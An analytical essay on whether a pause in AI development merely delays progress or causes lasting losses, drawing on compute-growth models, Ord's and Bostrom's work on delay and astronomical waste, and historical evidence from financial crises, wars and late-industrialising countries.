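Catch-up helps less with a long pause, because the laboratory can't save more time than the progress would have taken without the pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a companion paper on pauses agreed between countries, calculates that progress that takes 18 months at full speed would take 11.2 months after a one-year pause and 6.5 months after a two-year pause. By the same formula, it would take about one month after a five-year pause, so the last milestone would still be 43 months late.

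If society needs time to adjust to each new level of AI, a one-month climb would also defeat much of the purpose of waiting. Gan finds that catching up can lower the risk of catastrophe, since the laboratory spends fewer months operating each dangerous model. But this assumes that the risk from each advance is the same however quickly the laboratory makes it. If hurried advances are more dangerous, catching up could raise the risk instead. A government could prevent the catch-up by limiting the speed of progress after the pause, and every month of catch-up prevented would count as part of the delay.

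### How fast compute would grow

The figure of 5.2 months depends heavily on compute doubling every six months. That rate matches the historical growth in the compute used to train models, which is different from a laboratory's total stock of compute. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock has been growing about 2.2-fold a year, doubling every ten and a half months. At that rate, with an 18-month takeoff as before, a 12-month pause delays the last milestone by 7.2 months. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, because each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to the time between starting a project and deploying the result.

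Growing compute also changes the effect of a constant, permanent restriction, which in the long run behaves like a delay. One of the rules in Gan's comparison holds capability research to 7.7% of compute, instead of 50%, for the whole takeoff. If compute were constant, the laboratory would always do research at about two-fifths of its normal speed, and its path would be a stretched copy of the original. If compute doubles every six months, the restricted laboratory reaches each level of research capacity about 16 months after the unrestricted one. It finishes the takeoff 12 months late, and the delay would never exceed about 16 months, however long the takeoff lasted.

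Restricting compute growth has a more lasting effect. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete. In their model, capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithm quality, and improving algorithms requires experiments that also use compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of task length eventually halves too. After a disturbance, algorithmic progress returns to the rate that compute growth supports, with a half-life of months.

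Whitfill and colleagues checked the model by comparing large and small versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of language models in which the algorithms are the same and only the compute differs. The length of tasks the language models could complete rose with compute in roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, as the model requires, but two families are limited evidence and the line flattened somewhat at the top. They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. With that slowdown, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years late.

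Their model deliberately omits the possibility that AI researchers accelerate progress without more chips. If that happens, a limit on chips would hold AI back less than they predict. Even so, the length of a pause alone does not determine the delay. A year without research, while chips accumulate, may set progress back by much less than a year. If compute growth instead halved for two years and then recovered, compute would stay one year behind its old path, and a laboratory that depended on it would also be about a year behind.

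### What customers lose in Gan's scenario

Gan also estimates how much AI users lose from a delay, using the discounted value of AI services over five years. The value of a month's services rises with the square root of their quality times the compute that provides them. Quality rises tenfold over the takeoff.

In the stricter of two policies, the laboratory spends 12 months only on safety research, then follows its original path using an eighth of its compute. The rest goes to safety, so customers get nothing until the takeoff ends in month 30, and they lose 13% of the five-year value. In the less strict policy, the laboratory does only safety research for 7.5 months, then divides its compute between capability research (21%), safety (40%) and customers (39%), which reduces the loss to 4.1%.

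Both figures include more than the effect of delay, because both policies also move compute from customers to safety research. Gan's formula can separate the two effects. If customers keep their usual 45% of compute throughout a 12-month pause, and research then resumes at its old share, the loss is about 2.4%. If everything is 12 months late, including the growth of compute, the loss is about 53%. This loss is larger because growth in compute alone doubles the value of services every year once the takeoff is over, so a world whose compute was a year behind would get about half as much value.

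The gap between 2.4% and 53% shows how much the result depends on whether the chips are delayed too. The low figures also look less reassuring because they come from a model in which capability stops rising when the takeoff ends. The delayed laboratory therefore catches up fully, and the later years, which make up most of the total, are unaffected. Over only two years, the 13% policy loses everything and the 4.1% policy loses about half.

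Gan describes the inputs as judgements rather than estimates. The 18-month takeoff comes from the AI Futures Project, while the division of compute and the tenfold rise in quality are illustrations. Changing these inputs can change the results a lot. For example, with a 36-month takeoff, the loss under the stricter policy rises from 13% to 43%, because customers then get nothing until month 48 of the 60.

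### Restarting from further back

All of this assumes that compute keeps growing while research is paused. But AI companies buy a large share of the world's most advanced chips, so a pause in AI might also slow chip development and production.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* considers a paused AI programme more likely to follow the same path later than to catch up rapidly. It looked at several hundred graphs of technological progress and found hardly any sign of a rebound after an outside interruption. Investors fund new technologies because they expect large future profits, and a ban would lead them to invest elsewhere. The money might return quickly once the ban ended, but rebuilding the teams would take longer, since researchers would have changed careers and students would have chosen other subjects. A temporary ban is also likely to last longer than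 planned, because the coalition that passed it will probably still exist when it comes up for renewal, while the industry that opposes it will have become poorer and weaker.

If the whole state slips back during a pause, the restart is still a time shift, only a longer one. A programme that stops for one year, and loses what it had taken six months to build, is 18 months late. If only some parts of the state shrink, the path changes shape again, and Gan's equation gives an idea of the size of the effect:

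| Laboratory's compute during the 12-month pause | Months late at the end of the takeoff |
|---|---|
| Quadruples, as in Gan's scenario | 5.2 |
| Doubles | 8.4 |
| Stays the same | 12 |
| Falls by half | 16.1 |

(In each case compute doubles every six months again after the restart.)

The length of the delay therefore depends on the kind of pause. If a pause stopped only the training of more capable models, companies could still sell the models they already had, and a company with growing sales has a reason to keep buying chips. Compute would then probably keep growing, though perhaps more slowly, and the delay would be shorter than the pause. A pause that also restricted sales, or convinced investors that the restrictions would never end, could easily cause a delay longer than the pause.

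## Clocks that a slowdown does not stop

Chip factories can keep running during a pause in AI research, and other processes continue too. People get older, the Sun burns its hydrogen and distant galaxies move further away. The pause does not delay these processes, so if they affect the value of the future, the delayed path differs from the original in more than its timing.

### An end date that moves

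Ord's result that a delay swaps time at the final level for time at today's level holds only if humanity's end has a fixed date. In his essay for Forethought, Ord gives asteroids and supervolcanoes as causes that would strike on the same date however advanced people were. But a civilisation could also end because of the stage it had reached, for example by using up its resources too early or collapsing under accumulated bureaucracy. Ord's clearest example is a technology more destructive than nuclear weapons and easier to get, which leads to extinction soon after somebody discovers it. If the world reaches every stage a year late, it also discovers that technology a year late, so its end comes a year later.

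Suppose humanity's value per year is 1 today, rises linearly to 10 over the next century, and then stays at 10 until the end in year 1,000. The century of growth is worth 550 and the 900 years at 10 are worth 9,000, for a total of 9,550. Now add a one-year delay, during which value stays at 1.

If the end is fixed at year 1,000, only 899 years at the top remain:

1 + 550 + 8,990 = 9,541

The delay loses 9. If the end moves to year 1,001, all 900 years at the top remain:

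1 + 550 + 9,000 = 9,551

The delay gains 1. For the case where the end moves, Ord compares speeding up progress to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song. A delay is like playing the first track twice.

A permanent slowdown is even more sensitive to the kind of end:

| Change to the path | End date fixed | End date moves |
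|---|---|---|
| One-year delay | loses 9 | gains 1 |
| Ten-year delay | loses 90 | gains 10 |
| Permanent 1% slowdown | loses 4.5 | gains 96 |

In the bottom right cell, humanity goes through the same history but takes about 1,010 years, and spends most of them at the top.

Ord does not try to settle which kind of end is likelier. He points out that all the historical evidence that progress has made lives better leaves open whether it will also make the end come sooner. That is true, but the two possibilities are not evenly matched in size. If p is the probability that the end moves, the average effect of a delay is

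D × (today's level − (1 − p) × final level)

In the example, p has to be above 90% for a delay to be a gain on average, or above 99% if the final level is 100. (The same formula applies if the end date moves by only part of the delay, with p as that fraction.) So unless people are nearly certain that humanity will bring about its own end, the possibility that the end date moves reduces the expected loss from a delay but does not turn it into a gain.

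### Why growth models miss the question

Most economists don't have to choose between the two kinds of end, because progress in their models goes on forever, and the curve never runs out however far it is moved to the left. Ord finds this uncomfortably similar to a Ponzi scheme. Each year's people receive the benefits that the next year's people would have had, and no one goes without because there is no last year.

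The logistic example with a ceiling of 100 implicitly assumes a fixed end, because it sums output on both paths to the same distant date, M. This is why the one-year delay produces an undiscounted loss of 99 years of today's output. Summing the delayed path to M + 1 instead would turn that loss into a gain of one year of today's output.

With discounting, it makes almost no difference whether a delay also moves the end of the path. At a rate of 1% a year, the one-year delay in the thousand-year example loses about 5.7 in either case, and the two losses differ by less than 0.001. What happens in year 1,000 has almost no weight, so almost all of the loss comes from the good years arriving later. Ord thinks this is a poor reason to hurry if the end does move, because the people who gain would be "robbing tomorrow to pay for today".

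### Objections to the moving end

On the moving-end diagram, faster progress does a little good for perhaps billions of years and then a great deal of harm at the end. Some readers of Ord's essay found this hard to believe because they expected the effects of anything done today to fade within a few centuries. Ord replied that the date does not determine the quality of life in the year 3000, and that if every part of civilisation were a year further on, nothing obvious would pull it back.

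I think the answer works for a pure shift, but a real pause may not produce one.

If the delayed world catches up before the end, both paths finish at the same level on the same date, so the kind of end no longer matters. Gan's laboratory, which recovers more than half of a 12-month pause within two years, is a small example of such catching up.

A better objection starts from the fact that extinction is partly a matter of luck. Suppose that at each stage of development there is some yearly chance of extinction. A world that stands still for a year then repeats today's danger along with today's benefits. If that danger is h per year and the whole future is worth V, a short delay changes the total by about

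D × (today's level − h × V)

When V is 9,550, the gain from a moving end disappears once h exceeds one in 9,550, or about 0.01% a year. A longer or better future lowers that threshold. Ord similarly points out that speeding up could be worthwhile, even with a moving end, if it skipped a year of risk.

Whether a delay adds risk depends on the source of the danger. An extra year at today's stage adds a year of risk from nuclear arsenals, which are a threat for as long as they exist. Waiting a year before making a dangerous invention adds no risk from that invention, because it becomes a threat only once somebody makes it. The album comparison suits dangers from new inventions much better than dangers from existing arsenals.

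### Stars that burn unused

The best-known estimate of what humanity loses by waiting comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). It considers the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, which has roughly 10^13 stars. If an average star could support ten billion people, settling the supercluster one second later would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives. If the stars powered computers that simulated human minds, each second of delay would mean about 10^29 fewer lives.

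The second figure assumes that a computer built around one star might perform 10^42 operations per second and that one brain needs 10^17, which is a generous estimate. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^25 minds per star, and 10^38 in the supercluster. If each mind lives for a century, a century's delay means that 10^38 lives are never lived. Nobody has built any of this technology, and Bostrom says the exact numbers matter less than how large they are.

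This is Ord's fixed end date again, with a gigantic final level. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses them, so starting a year late loses one year at full size. Galaxies last for billions of years, so that year is less than a billionth of the total. Bostrom therefore concludes that people who want to maximise total welfare should care far more about safety than speed. By his reckoning, they should accept a delay of more than ten million years, which is 1% of a billion, to reduce the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point.

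### Galaxies that pass out of reach

Waiting also shrinks the region that anyone could ever settle. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, light that leaves today can only ever reach a limited distance, which astronomers call the event horizon. *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) explains that people can still see many galaxies beyond it, but only by light they gave off long ago. No spacecraft that leaves now could reach those galaxies, however fast it flew.

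The loss is slow, at about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies each year, according to Ord (2020) in *The precipice*. The size of the horizon, roughly 16.5 billion light-years at today's distances, provides a rough check. Light that leaves a year later falls about one light-year short of the old limit. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so the reachable region shrinks by 3 parts in 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. With around 20 billion galaxies in reach, that is about four galaxies a year.

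We might also expect the rate of decay to be small without measuring it. Paul Christiano argues that because the universe is around ten billion years old, it would be surprising if its resources were now decaying by much more than one part in ten billion a year (repeated in an Effective Altruism Forum entry on astronomical waste, edited by Pablo, 2023).

In the terms of the time-shift model, a delay lowers the ceiling, K, as well as postponing its arrival. If value is proportional to the number of galaxies settled, a one-year delay permanently lowers the ceiling by one part in five billion. Over a million years at the ceiling, this reduction adds only 0.02% to the loss from arriving late. Over five billion years the two losses are equal, and over a trillion years the loss from the lower ceiling is 200 times as large. The pure shift therefore leaves out most of the loss if humanity has an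 extremely long future among the galaxies.

But the loss from receding galaxies remains one part in five billion of that future. Ord argues that this share should guide strategy, and that their recession is no reason for haste. As with a high ceiling, he is right if waiting improves the odds of survival, but not if it brings only a benefit of fixed size. Even four galaxies might be a lot to give up for such a benefit, at least for someone who gives full weight to people who may never exist.

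### People who die while they wait

Concern for people who already exist gives a very different reason to hurry. If a slowdown simply shifts the whole growth path back by a year, the prosperity and medicine of 2060 arrive intact in 2061, but some of the people who would have enjoyed them will have died. Ageing gives each person something like a fixed end date, which only better medicine can move.

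Bostrom wrote in 2003 that someone who cares mainly about existing people has to balance safety against speed, because those people must stay alive long enough to benefit. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) estimates how large the loss from delay might be. It starts from the 170,000 people who die every day and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

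The average person alive today has about 40 years left, which is life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30), rounded. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence, if it goes well, would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07% a year. If it never rose with age, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

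The model also simplifies mortality before superintelligence, to a constant 1 in 40 each year. Set aside the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, which Bostrom includes but which is not a cost of waiting. If it arrives after D years, the average person can then expect to live for

40 + 1,360 × e^(−D/40) years

With no delay, this is 1,400 years. A one-year delay reduces it by about 34 years, and a ten-year delay by about 300. The losses are large because 2.5% of people die in each year of delay, and each of them misses more than a thousand years of life.

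The 2.5% annual death rate is too high for the next few years. It implies about 200 million deaths a year among 8.2 billion people, but the actual toll is 62 million (170,000 a day). A constant 2.5% rate gives the right average remaining lifespan but puts too many deaths early, since most people die old. With the actual death toll, a one-year delay reduces the average person's expected life by about 10 years instead of 34. The error shrinks for long delays because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age.

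The assumed lifespan matters even more than the death rate. The table gives the average loss from a one-year delay, and every row except the second uses the constant rate of 1 in 40.

| Assumption | Life-years lost per person |
|---|---|
| AI raises remaining life expectancy to 1,400 years | 34 |
| The same, with the actual number of deaths | about 10 |
| The same as the first row, with life-years discounted at 3% a year | 0.8 |
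| AI raises remaining life expectancy only to 60 years | 0.5 |

Bostrom also considers the last case, in which AI improves medicine but does not stop ageing. Each person then loses about six months of life from a one-year delay. That is a large total across eight billion people, but far less than 34 years each. He also doubts that people value a 1,400-year life 35 times as much as a 40-year one. Using a curvature from health economics studies, he values the longer life at about 14 times the shorter one.

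On Bostrom's assumptions, the old and the sick also have much more to lose from waiting than the young. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country loses almost nothing from a one-year delay, because their death rate is already what it would be with superintelligence. Someone with a 5% chance of dying within the year loses nearly 70 years of expected life. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the worst off would generally make the loss from waiting count for more.

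### Medicine during the delay

The death rate need not stay where it is while people wait. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that ordinary medicine will cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting fifty years for superintelligence would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. (Five years at the present rate and forty-five at a tenth of it come to 9.5.)

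Such a breakthrough could come from research unrelated to AI, or from AI systems that fall short of superintelligence. The paper shows how it would change the best length of a pause but doesn't estimate its probability. This omission is important because a treatment that arrived in time for most people now alive would remove most of the loss. In the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) would be a good reason to wait longer. He noted that longevity research has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics.

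The death rate could also rise during a delay. Bostrom worries that AI systems just short of superintelligence might help people make new biological weapons or provoke a major war. He thinks any sudden change in mortality around that time would more likely be for the worse, since new medicines take years to test and distribute. A doubled death rate would roughly double the loss from each year of waiting.

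### Whether life-years measure what people want

The most serious criticism of Bostrom's calculation, which Haggstrom makes in *Full speed ahead!*, is that it counts only the length and quality of people's own lives. Many people, including Haggstrom, also care about generations that do not exist yet, and the calculation leaves out those wishes even though the people who have them are alive today.

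Bostrom discusses concern for other people, but only those already alive. Grandparents might want a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren might want haste for their grandparents' sake, and he expects these preferences to roughly cancel. Concern for people not yet born is not offset in this way, because they are not at risk of dying of old age soon.

In his replies to similar comments, Bostrom said that he does not regard the interests of existing people as the whole of ethics, and that he studied them separately because they may be one part of a more plausible view. That approach is reasonable, and the deaths are still just as real. But it means that the 34 years, or the 10, is not the total loss to people now alive by their own standards. Someone who would gladly give up a year of expected life to leave their descendants a safer world loses less from a delay than the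 model implies.

### Which clocks matter to whom

For anyone who discounts welfare at even 1% a year, human ageing is the only one of these clocks that matters much. Deaths in the next few decades keep most of their weight, while the end of humanity and the recession of the galaxies have almost none unless they are very near. Estimates of discounted output can therefore ignore the end date, but they leave out the deaths unless someone adds them separately.

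Without discounting, and with future people counting as much as present ones, the end date matters most, because it determines whether a pure delay is a loss at all. The deaths of people now alive count for little by comparison. On Bostrom's assumptions, the 62 million people who die in a year would each lose about 1,400 years, or 87 billion life-years in total. One lost year for his biological population of 10^23 is about a trillion times as much. Even without space settlement, this way of counting gives the deaths less weight if the Earth can support only a fixed number of people, because others will live the years that the dead miss.

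If only people now alive count, the order reverses. An end date far beyond their lifetimes is irrelevant, and receding galaxies matter only if some of these people live long enough to travel there, which is unlikely. Almost all of the loss comes from people dying before the new medicine arrives and from others living poorer lives while they wait.

Most people probably give some weight to both groups, and for them the deaths are the hardest part of a delay to dismiss. The deaths are also the part governments could do most to reduce. No one can stop galaxies from receding, but a pause on more capable AI systems need not stop medical research, and governments could spend more on that research during the pause.

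## What past interruptions and late starts show

No country has stopped developing AI for a few years and then resumed, so evidence on whether a pause would only delay growth along the same path has to come from other cases. Financial crises, depressions and wars have interrupted growth often enough for economists to study what follows. Countries that industrialised long after Britain are the closest historical examples of a delayed growth path.

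### Telling a delay from a recovery

On a graph of the logarithm of output, steady growth is a straight line. To measure the effect of an interruption, economists extend the earlier line and check how far below it output is five, ten or twenty years later. If growth runs faster than before until the gap closes, the economy has made up the delay. If growth only returns to its old rate, output follows a parallel line below the old one, as it would after a time shift. If growth stays slower than before, the economy falls further behind every year.

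Under steady growth a delay is equivalent to a permanent percentage loss, so one can convert a lasting loss into years. An economy that grows at rate g and has lost a share L of its output is late by

−ln(1 − L) / g

A 10% loss at 2% growth amounts to 5.3 years.

This also means that nobody can distinguish an economy that has lost 10% of its output from one that has lost 5.3 years unless growth changes. If growth later rose to 10% a year, the economy that was 5.3 years late would end up 41% below its old path, while the other would still be 10% below. Nearly all the historical evidence comes from economies growing by a few per cent a year, so it can show whether a loss lasts but rarely whether the gap would widen if growth rose sharply.

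A slow recovery is also hard to distinguish from no recovery. Suppose a fraction α of this year's gap remains next year. If α = 1, the gap never closes, which statisticians call a unit root. If α = 0.95, half the gap closes in 13.5 years, and if α = 0.98, that takes 34 years. A century of data from one country contains too few large shocks to distinguish these cases reliably.

Cerra, Fatás and Saxena, in *Hysteresis and Business Cycles*, describe a long debate among economists over whether economies return to their earlier trend after a shock. In 1982 Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser tested 14 long American economic series. For 13 of them, the tests could rule out neither a unit root, which would mean that shocks have permanent effects, nor a slow return to trend. Later statisticians found a unit root in seven of the same series or in only three, depending on their starting assumptions.

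### Lasting losses after financial crises

Crises are rare in any one country but common worldwide, so it helps to study many countries at once. Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, related each country's growth to its growth in earlier years and to whether a crisis had struck. They then used the resulting equation to trace output after a crisis. On average, output fell and did not return to its old trend. The losses in the table come from a sample of 190 countries, and the last column converts them into years of growth at 2%.

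| Type of crisis | Lasting loss of output | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of payments (a country runs short of foreign money) | 5% | 2.6 years |
| Banking | 10% | 5.3 years |
| Both at once | 15% | 8.1 years |

The loss from a currency crisis was still there after a decade, and some kinds of political crisis had similarly persistent effects. Output partly rebounded after civil wars, however, and Blattman, commenting on the charts, called that rebound rapid and substantial.

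Cerra and Saxena (2018), in *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions*, used data from 1974 to 2012 and found that countries do not typically boom before crises or recessions. This is evidence against the objection that the economy was above its sustainable level before the crisis, so the old trend would not have continued anyway. Cerra and Saxena also found lasting losses after every type of recession, including those that began with small policy mistakes. They note that the gap between actual and potential output in the United States closed after 2008 largely because economists lowered their estimates of potential output.

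Teulings and Zubanov (2010), in *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?*, raised the more technical objection that running one equation forward assumes the effect of a crisis fades as quickly as that of any other shock. In one example, a crisis has no effect after a year, but the standard method finds that 63% of the loss remains. They therefore estimated the loss at each later date directly, by relating output several years ahead to whether a banking crisis had just begun. In data from 99 countries between 1974 and 2001, output was still about 10% lower after five years, with little sign of recovery afterwards. The loss was about 14% in Africa and 6% elsewhere. The main finding therefore holds up under a method better able to detect recovery, although outside Africa the equivalent delay is only about three years.

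The United States seems to be an exception. Milton Friedman compared its economy to a string glued lightly to the underside of a board, which springs back to where it was after being plucked down. Cerra and colleagues report that, in models that allow for such a rebound, recessions have only small permanent effects in the United States but large ones in other countries. The United States is therefore a poor guide to what usually happens after a recession, even though its economy is the best studied in the world.

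The period since 2008 looks more like a case of falling further behind. A decade after the financial crisis, output in the advanced economies was still well below its earlier trend. The Bank of Finland Bulletin describes a drop in the level of GDP followed by a lasting decline in its growth rate. The decline came largely from weak growth in total factor productivity, the part of output that the amount of labour and machinery does not explain. But productivity was also weak in countries that recovered well from the crisis, so some of the slowdown might have happened without it.

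### The Depression and the world wars

The United States after the Great Depression is the best example of an economy that made up a delay. According to *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2015), output per person fell by nearly 20% in four years but passed its previous peak by 1939, and ten years later the country was back to steady growth. From 1870 to 2014, output per person stayed close to a line rising by 2% a year, and Jones finds it remarkable that such a severe slump was temporary.

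Passing the old peak is a much weaker test of recovery than returning to the old trend. Growth had averaged 1.76% a year between 1870 and 1929, so by 1939 the trend was 19% above the 1929 level. An economy that had just regained its 1929 level was about ten years behind the trend, and it made up those years only later.

The 2% line also makes the return look neater than it was, because it is drawn through the years after the Depression as well as those before. Growth averaged 2.23% a year from 1929 to 2007, and output per person in 2007 was about 43% above a line that extends the earlier rate of 1.76%. (This number is sensitive to the choice of years and data for the earlier trend.) The United States did more than return to its old path, but it may still have been behind where it would have been without the Depression. Suppose growth would have risen to 2.23% in 1929 in any case, and the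 Depression delayed output by five years. Output would then have crossed the extended old trend around 1953 but remained five years late permanently.

The same problem affects studies of other countries. Ben-David and Papell (1995), in *The great wars, the great crash, and steady state growth*, asked whether the wars and the Depression had changed countries' long-run growth. They allowed a country's trend to break instead of assuming one straight line throughout. Ben-David, Lumsdaine and Papell (1998), in *Unit Roots, Postwar Slowdowns and Long-Run Growth*, allowed two breaks over roughly 120 years. Most countries, including most of those that slowed down after the war, grew faster after the second break than in the decades before the first, so their growth did not simply resume its old path some years late.

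When the model allows two breaks in the trend, the evidence favours a return to trend over a unit root in three-quarters of the countries, compared with about half when it allows only one. This result applies only to the smaller shocks, because the model treats the largest ones as breaks in the trend. A long worldwide pause in AI would be a large and unusual event, so the result does not show that the world would make up the delay.

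### Bombed cities

Cities recover from destruction better than economies recover from banking crises. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), Davis and Weinstein studied the population of Japan's regions from the Stone Age to modern times and used the Allied bombing in the Second World War to test whether a city's size depends mostly on its history. Bombed cities returned to their prewar population trends in only about two decades, according to Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, whereas badly bombed cities should have stayed smaller if history mattered most. In a follow-up covering 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries, Davis and Weinstein found that a bombed city typically regained its share of the country's manufacturing and even the particular industries it had before.

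This is strong evidence that destruction need not change where an economy is heading. It is much weaker evidence about delay, because the studies compare cities with each other. If the war had set every Japanese city back by ten years, their relative sizes would have stayed the same and the studies would not have detected the delay. A bombed city can also draw people and investment from places that were not bombed, which the world as a whole cannot do.

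Broadstreet reports that West German cities recovered much as Japanese ones did, while East German cities did not. One obvious difference is that East Germany became a centrally planned economy. If that is the reason, an interrupted system returns to its old path only when it restarts under rules like those it had before. An AI industry that restarted under permanent speed limits would be closer to the East German case.

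### Britain and Mali

Income per person in Britain was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, according to Coefficient Giving. Britain's growth sped up during the Industrial Revolution, while Mali's sped up much later and by less. If Mali had followed Britain's accelerating path at a fixed lag, the gap would also have widened, but not by the amount observed.

Jones's figures for Western Europe and the United States roughly show the path Mali would be copying. Output per person grew by an average of 0.15% a year in the three centuries before 1820 and 1.94% a year from 1900 to 2006. A country 50 years behind on that path would have been 7% poorer than the leaders in 1800, and the leaders would now be about 2.6 times as rich as it is. No lag can produce a fivefold gap in 1800, because a fifth of Western income in 1820 was about $250 a year (in 1990 dollars), which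 is below the lowest figure in Jones's table, $420 for the year 1000. Today's gap would put Mali roughly where the West was in 1700, a lag of three hundred years.

A lag combined with a permanent difference in income can match the gap at both dates, but this doesn't test the model, because two adjustable numbers can nearly always fit two observations. In this version, Western countries would always be a little over four times as rich as Mali for reasons other than the lag, and a lag of about 90 years would account for the rest of the gap.

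Cerra and Saxena (2018) attribute the gap to recessions rather than a lag. Poor countries have deeper and more frequent recessions, and each one leaves a permanent loss of output. If Mali had suffered about 15 more permanent losses of 10% than Britain since 1800, the gap between them would have grown from fivefold to 25-fold even if both countries had otherwise grown at the same rate.

### How late technologies arrive and how much people use them

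In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri estimated how 25 major technologies spread through 139 countries over about two centuries. For each technology and country, they separated the arrival lag (the years between invention and first use) from the intensity of use after it arrived.

On a graph of use over time, a late arrival moves a country's curve to the right and light use moves it down. Where the curve is straight the two look identical, which is the same difficulty that affects lasting losses of output. Comin and Mestieri get around it by using the part of the curve that bends, though the resulting lags are imprecise. Latham-Proença gives these figures for years from invention to arrival:

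| Technology | Average | Early adopters (10th percentile) | Late adopters (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Personal computers | 14 | 11 | 17 |
| Mobile phones | 14 | 11 | 19 |
| All 25 technologies | 42 | 8 | 82 |

Even early adopters wait a few years after an invention, so the lag behind the leaders is roughly the difference between the last two columns. It is six years for the internet and computers and eight for mobile phones. At 2% growth, an eight-year lag in everything would leave the leaders only about 17% richer. Even an 82-year lag would leave them about five times richer, far less than the 25-fold gap between Britain and Mali.

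Arrival lags have shrunk over the two centuries, which on its own should have brought incomes closer together, but the gaps in intensity of use have widened. On average, countries outside the West use a technology at 47% of the Western intensity, and Comin and Mestieri attribute most of the divergence in incomes since the mid-1800s to this difference. While use is still growing, a country that uses a technology less can look like one that adopted it later. If use grows by 5% a year, a country at 47% of the Western level seems to be 15 years behind. But when use in the West levels off, the other country's use levels off at less than half the Western level and never catches up.

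Late starters therefore look more like countries on a lower growth path than countries following the leader's path after a delay. Latham-Proença's model of late AI adoption uses these lags. He accounts for lighter use by adding a few years to the delay, but acknowledges that no number of years can reproduce a permanent shortfall. He notes that the lags come from technologies with ordinary payoffs, such as tractors and telephones. Much larger profits from AI might speed up its adoption where firms lack only a reason to invest, but would help less where they lack electricity, skilled workers or foreign currency.

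### What carries over to a worldwide AI slowdown

The size of the losses after financial crises does not indicate how large the losses from an AI slowdown would be. *Estimating Hysteresis Effects*, a study of permanent losses in the United States, traces them to lower employment and investment and finds that output per worker was largely unaffected. People who are unemployed for a long time often stop looking for work, and the least productive workers suffer most. An AI slowdown would not put people out of work in this way, and it might keep some of them in jobs that machines would otherwise have taken.

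The losses could apply directly if an AI slowdown caused a banking crisis. Investors have put trillions of dollars into AI, and a sudden, strict pause could ruin enough of them to trigger one. Going by the historical averages, the world might lose something like 10% of output, in addition to the delay in whatever AI makes possible. A slowdown that investors could anticipate would carry less of this risk.

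The lack of an automatic rebound is more relevant. Most of the countries in Cerra and Saxena's sample had idle workers and factories that could start up again, and they could copy technology that had kept improving abroad, but on average they did not regain their old trends. A worldwide AI pause would leave no leader to copy, so any catch-up would depend on what had built up during the pause, such as chips.

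The American recovery from the Depression is the best precedent for that kind of catch-up. The recovery makes sense if knowledge kept growing in the 1930s while workers and factories stood idle, because the economy could then catch up quickly by rehiring people. An AI pause would instead leave a shortage of research, which laboratories could not make up by rehiring.

The closest parallel to an AI pause comes from economists who think that financial crises slow technological progress. A VoxEU column uses this idea to explain why output lost in a crisis does not come back. If the idea is right, countries do not later make up the research they skip, and the time shift assumes the same about AI research. But it is still a hypothesis, and evidence that output per worker hardly changes in American slumps counts against it in the United States.

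Little of the evidence from late starters applies if everyone slows down together. The gaps in intensity of use presumably come from the same local obstacles that delay automation in poor countries, and a worldwide pause need not make those obstacles worse. The evidence is much more relevant if only one country slows down. That country could copy the leaders, and the recent arrival lags suggest it might have the technology within six to eight years even if it invented none of it. The greater risk is that its firms would keep using AI less than firms elsewhere long after the technology arrived.
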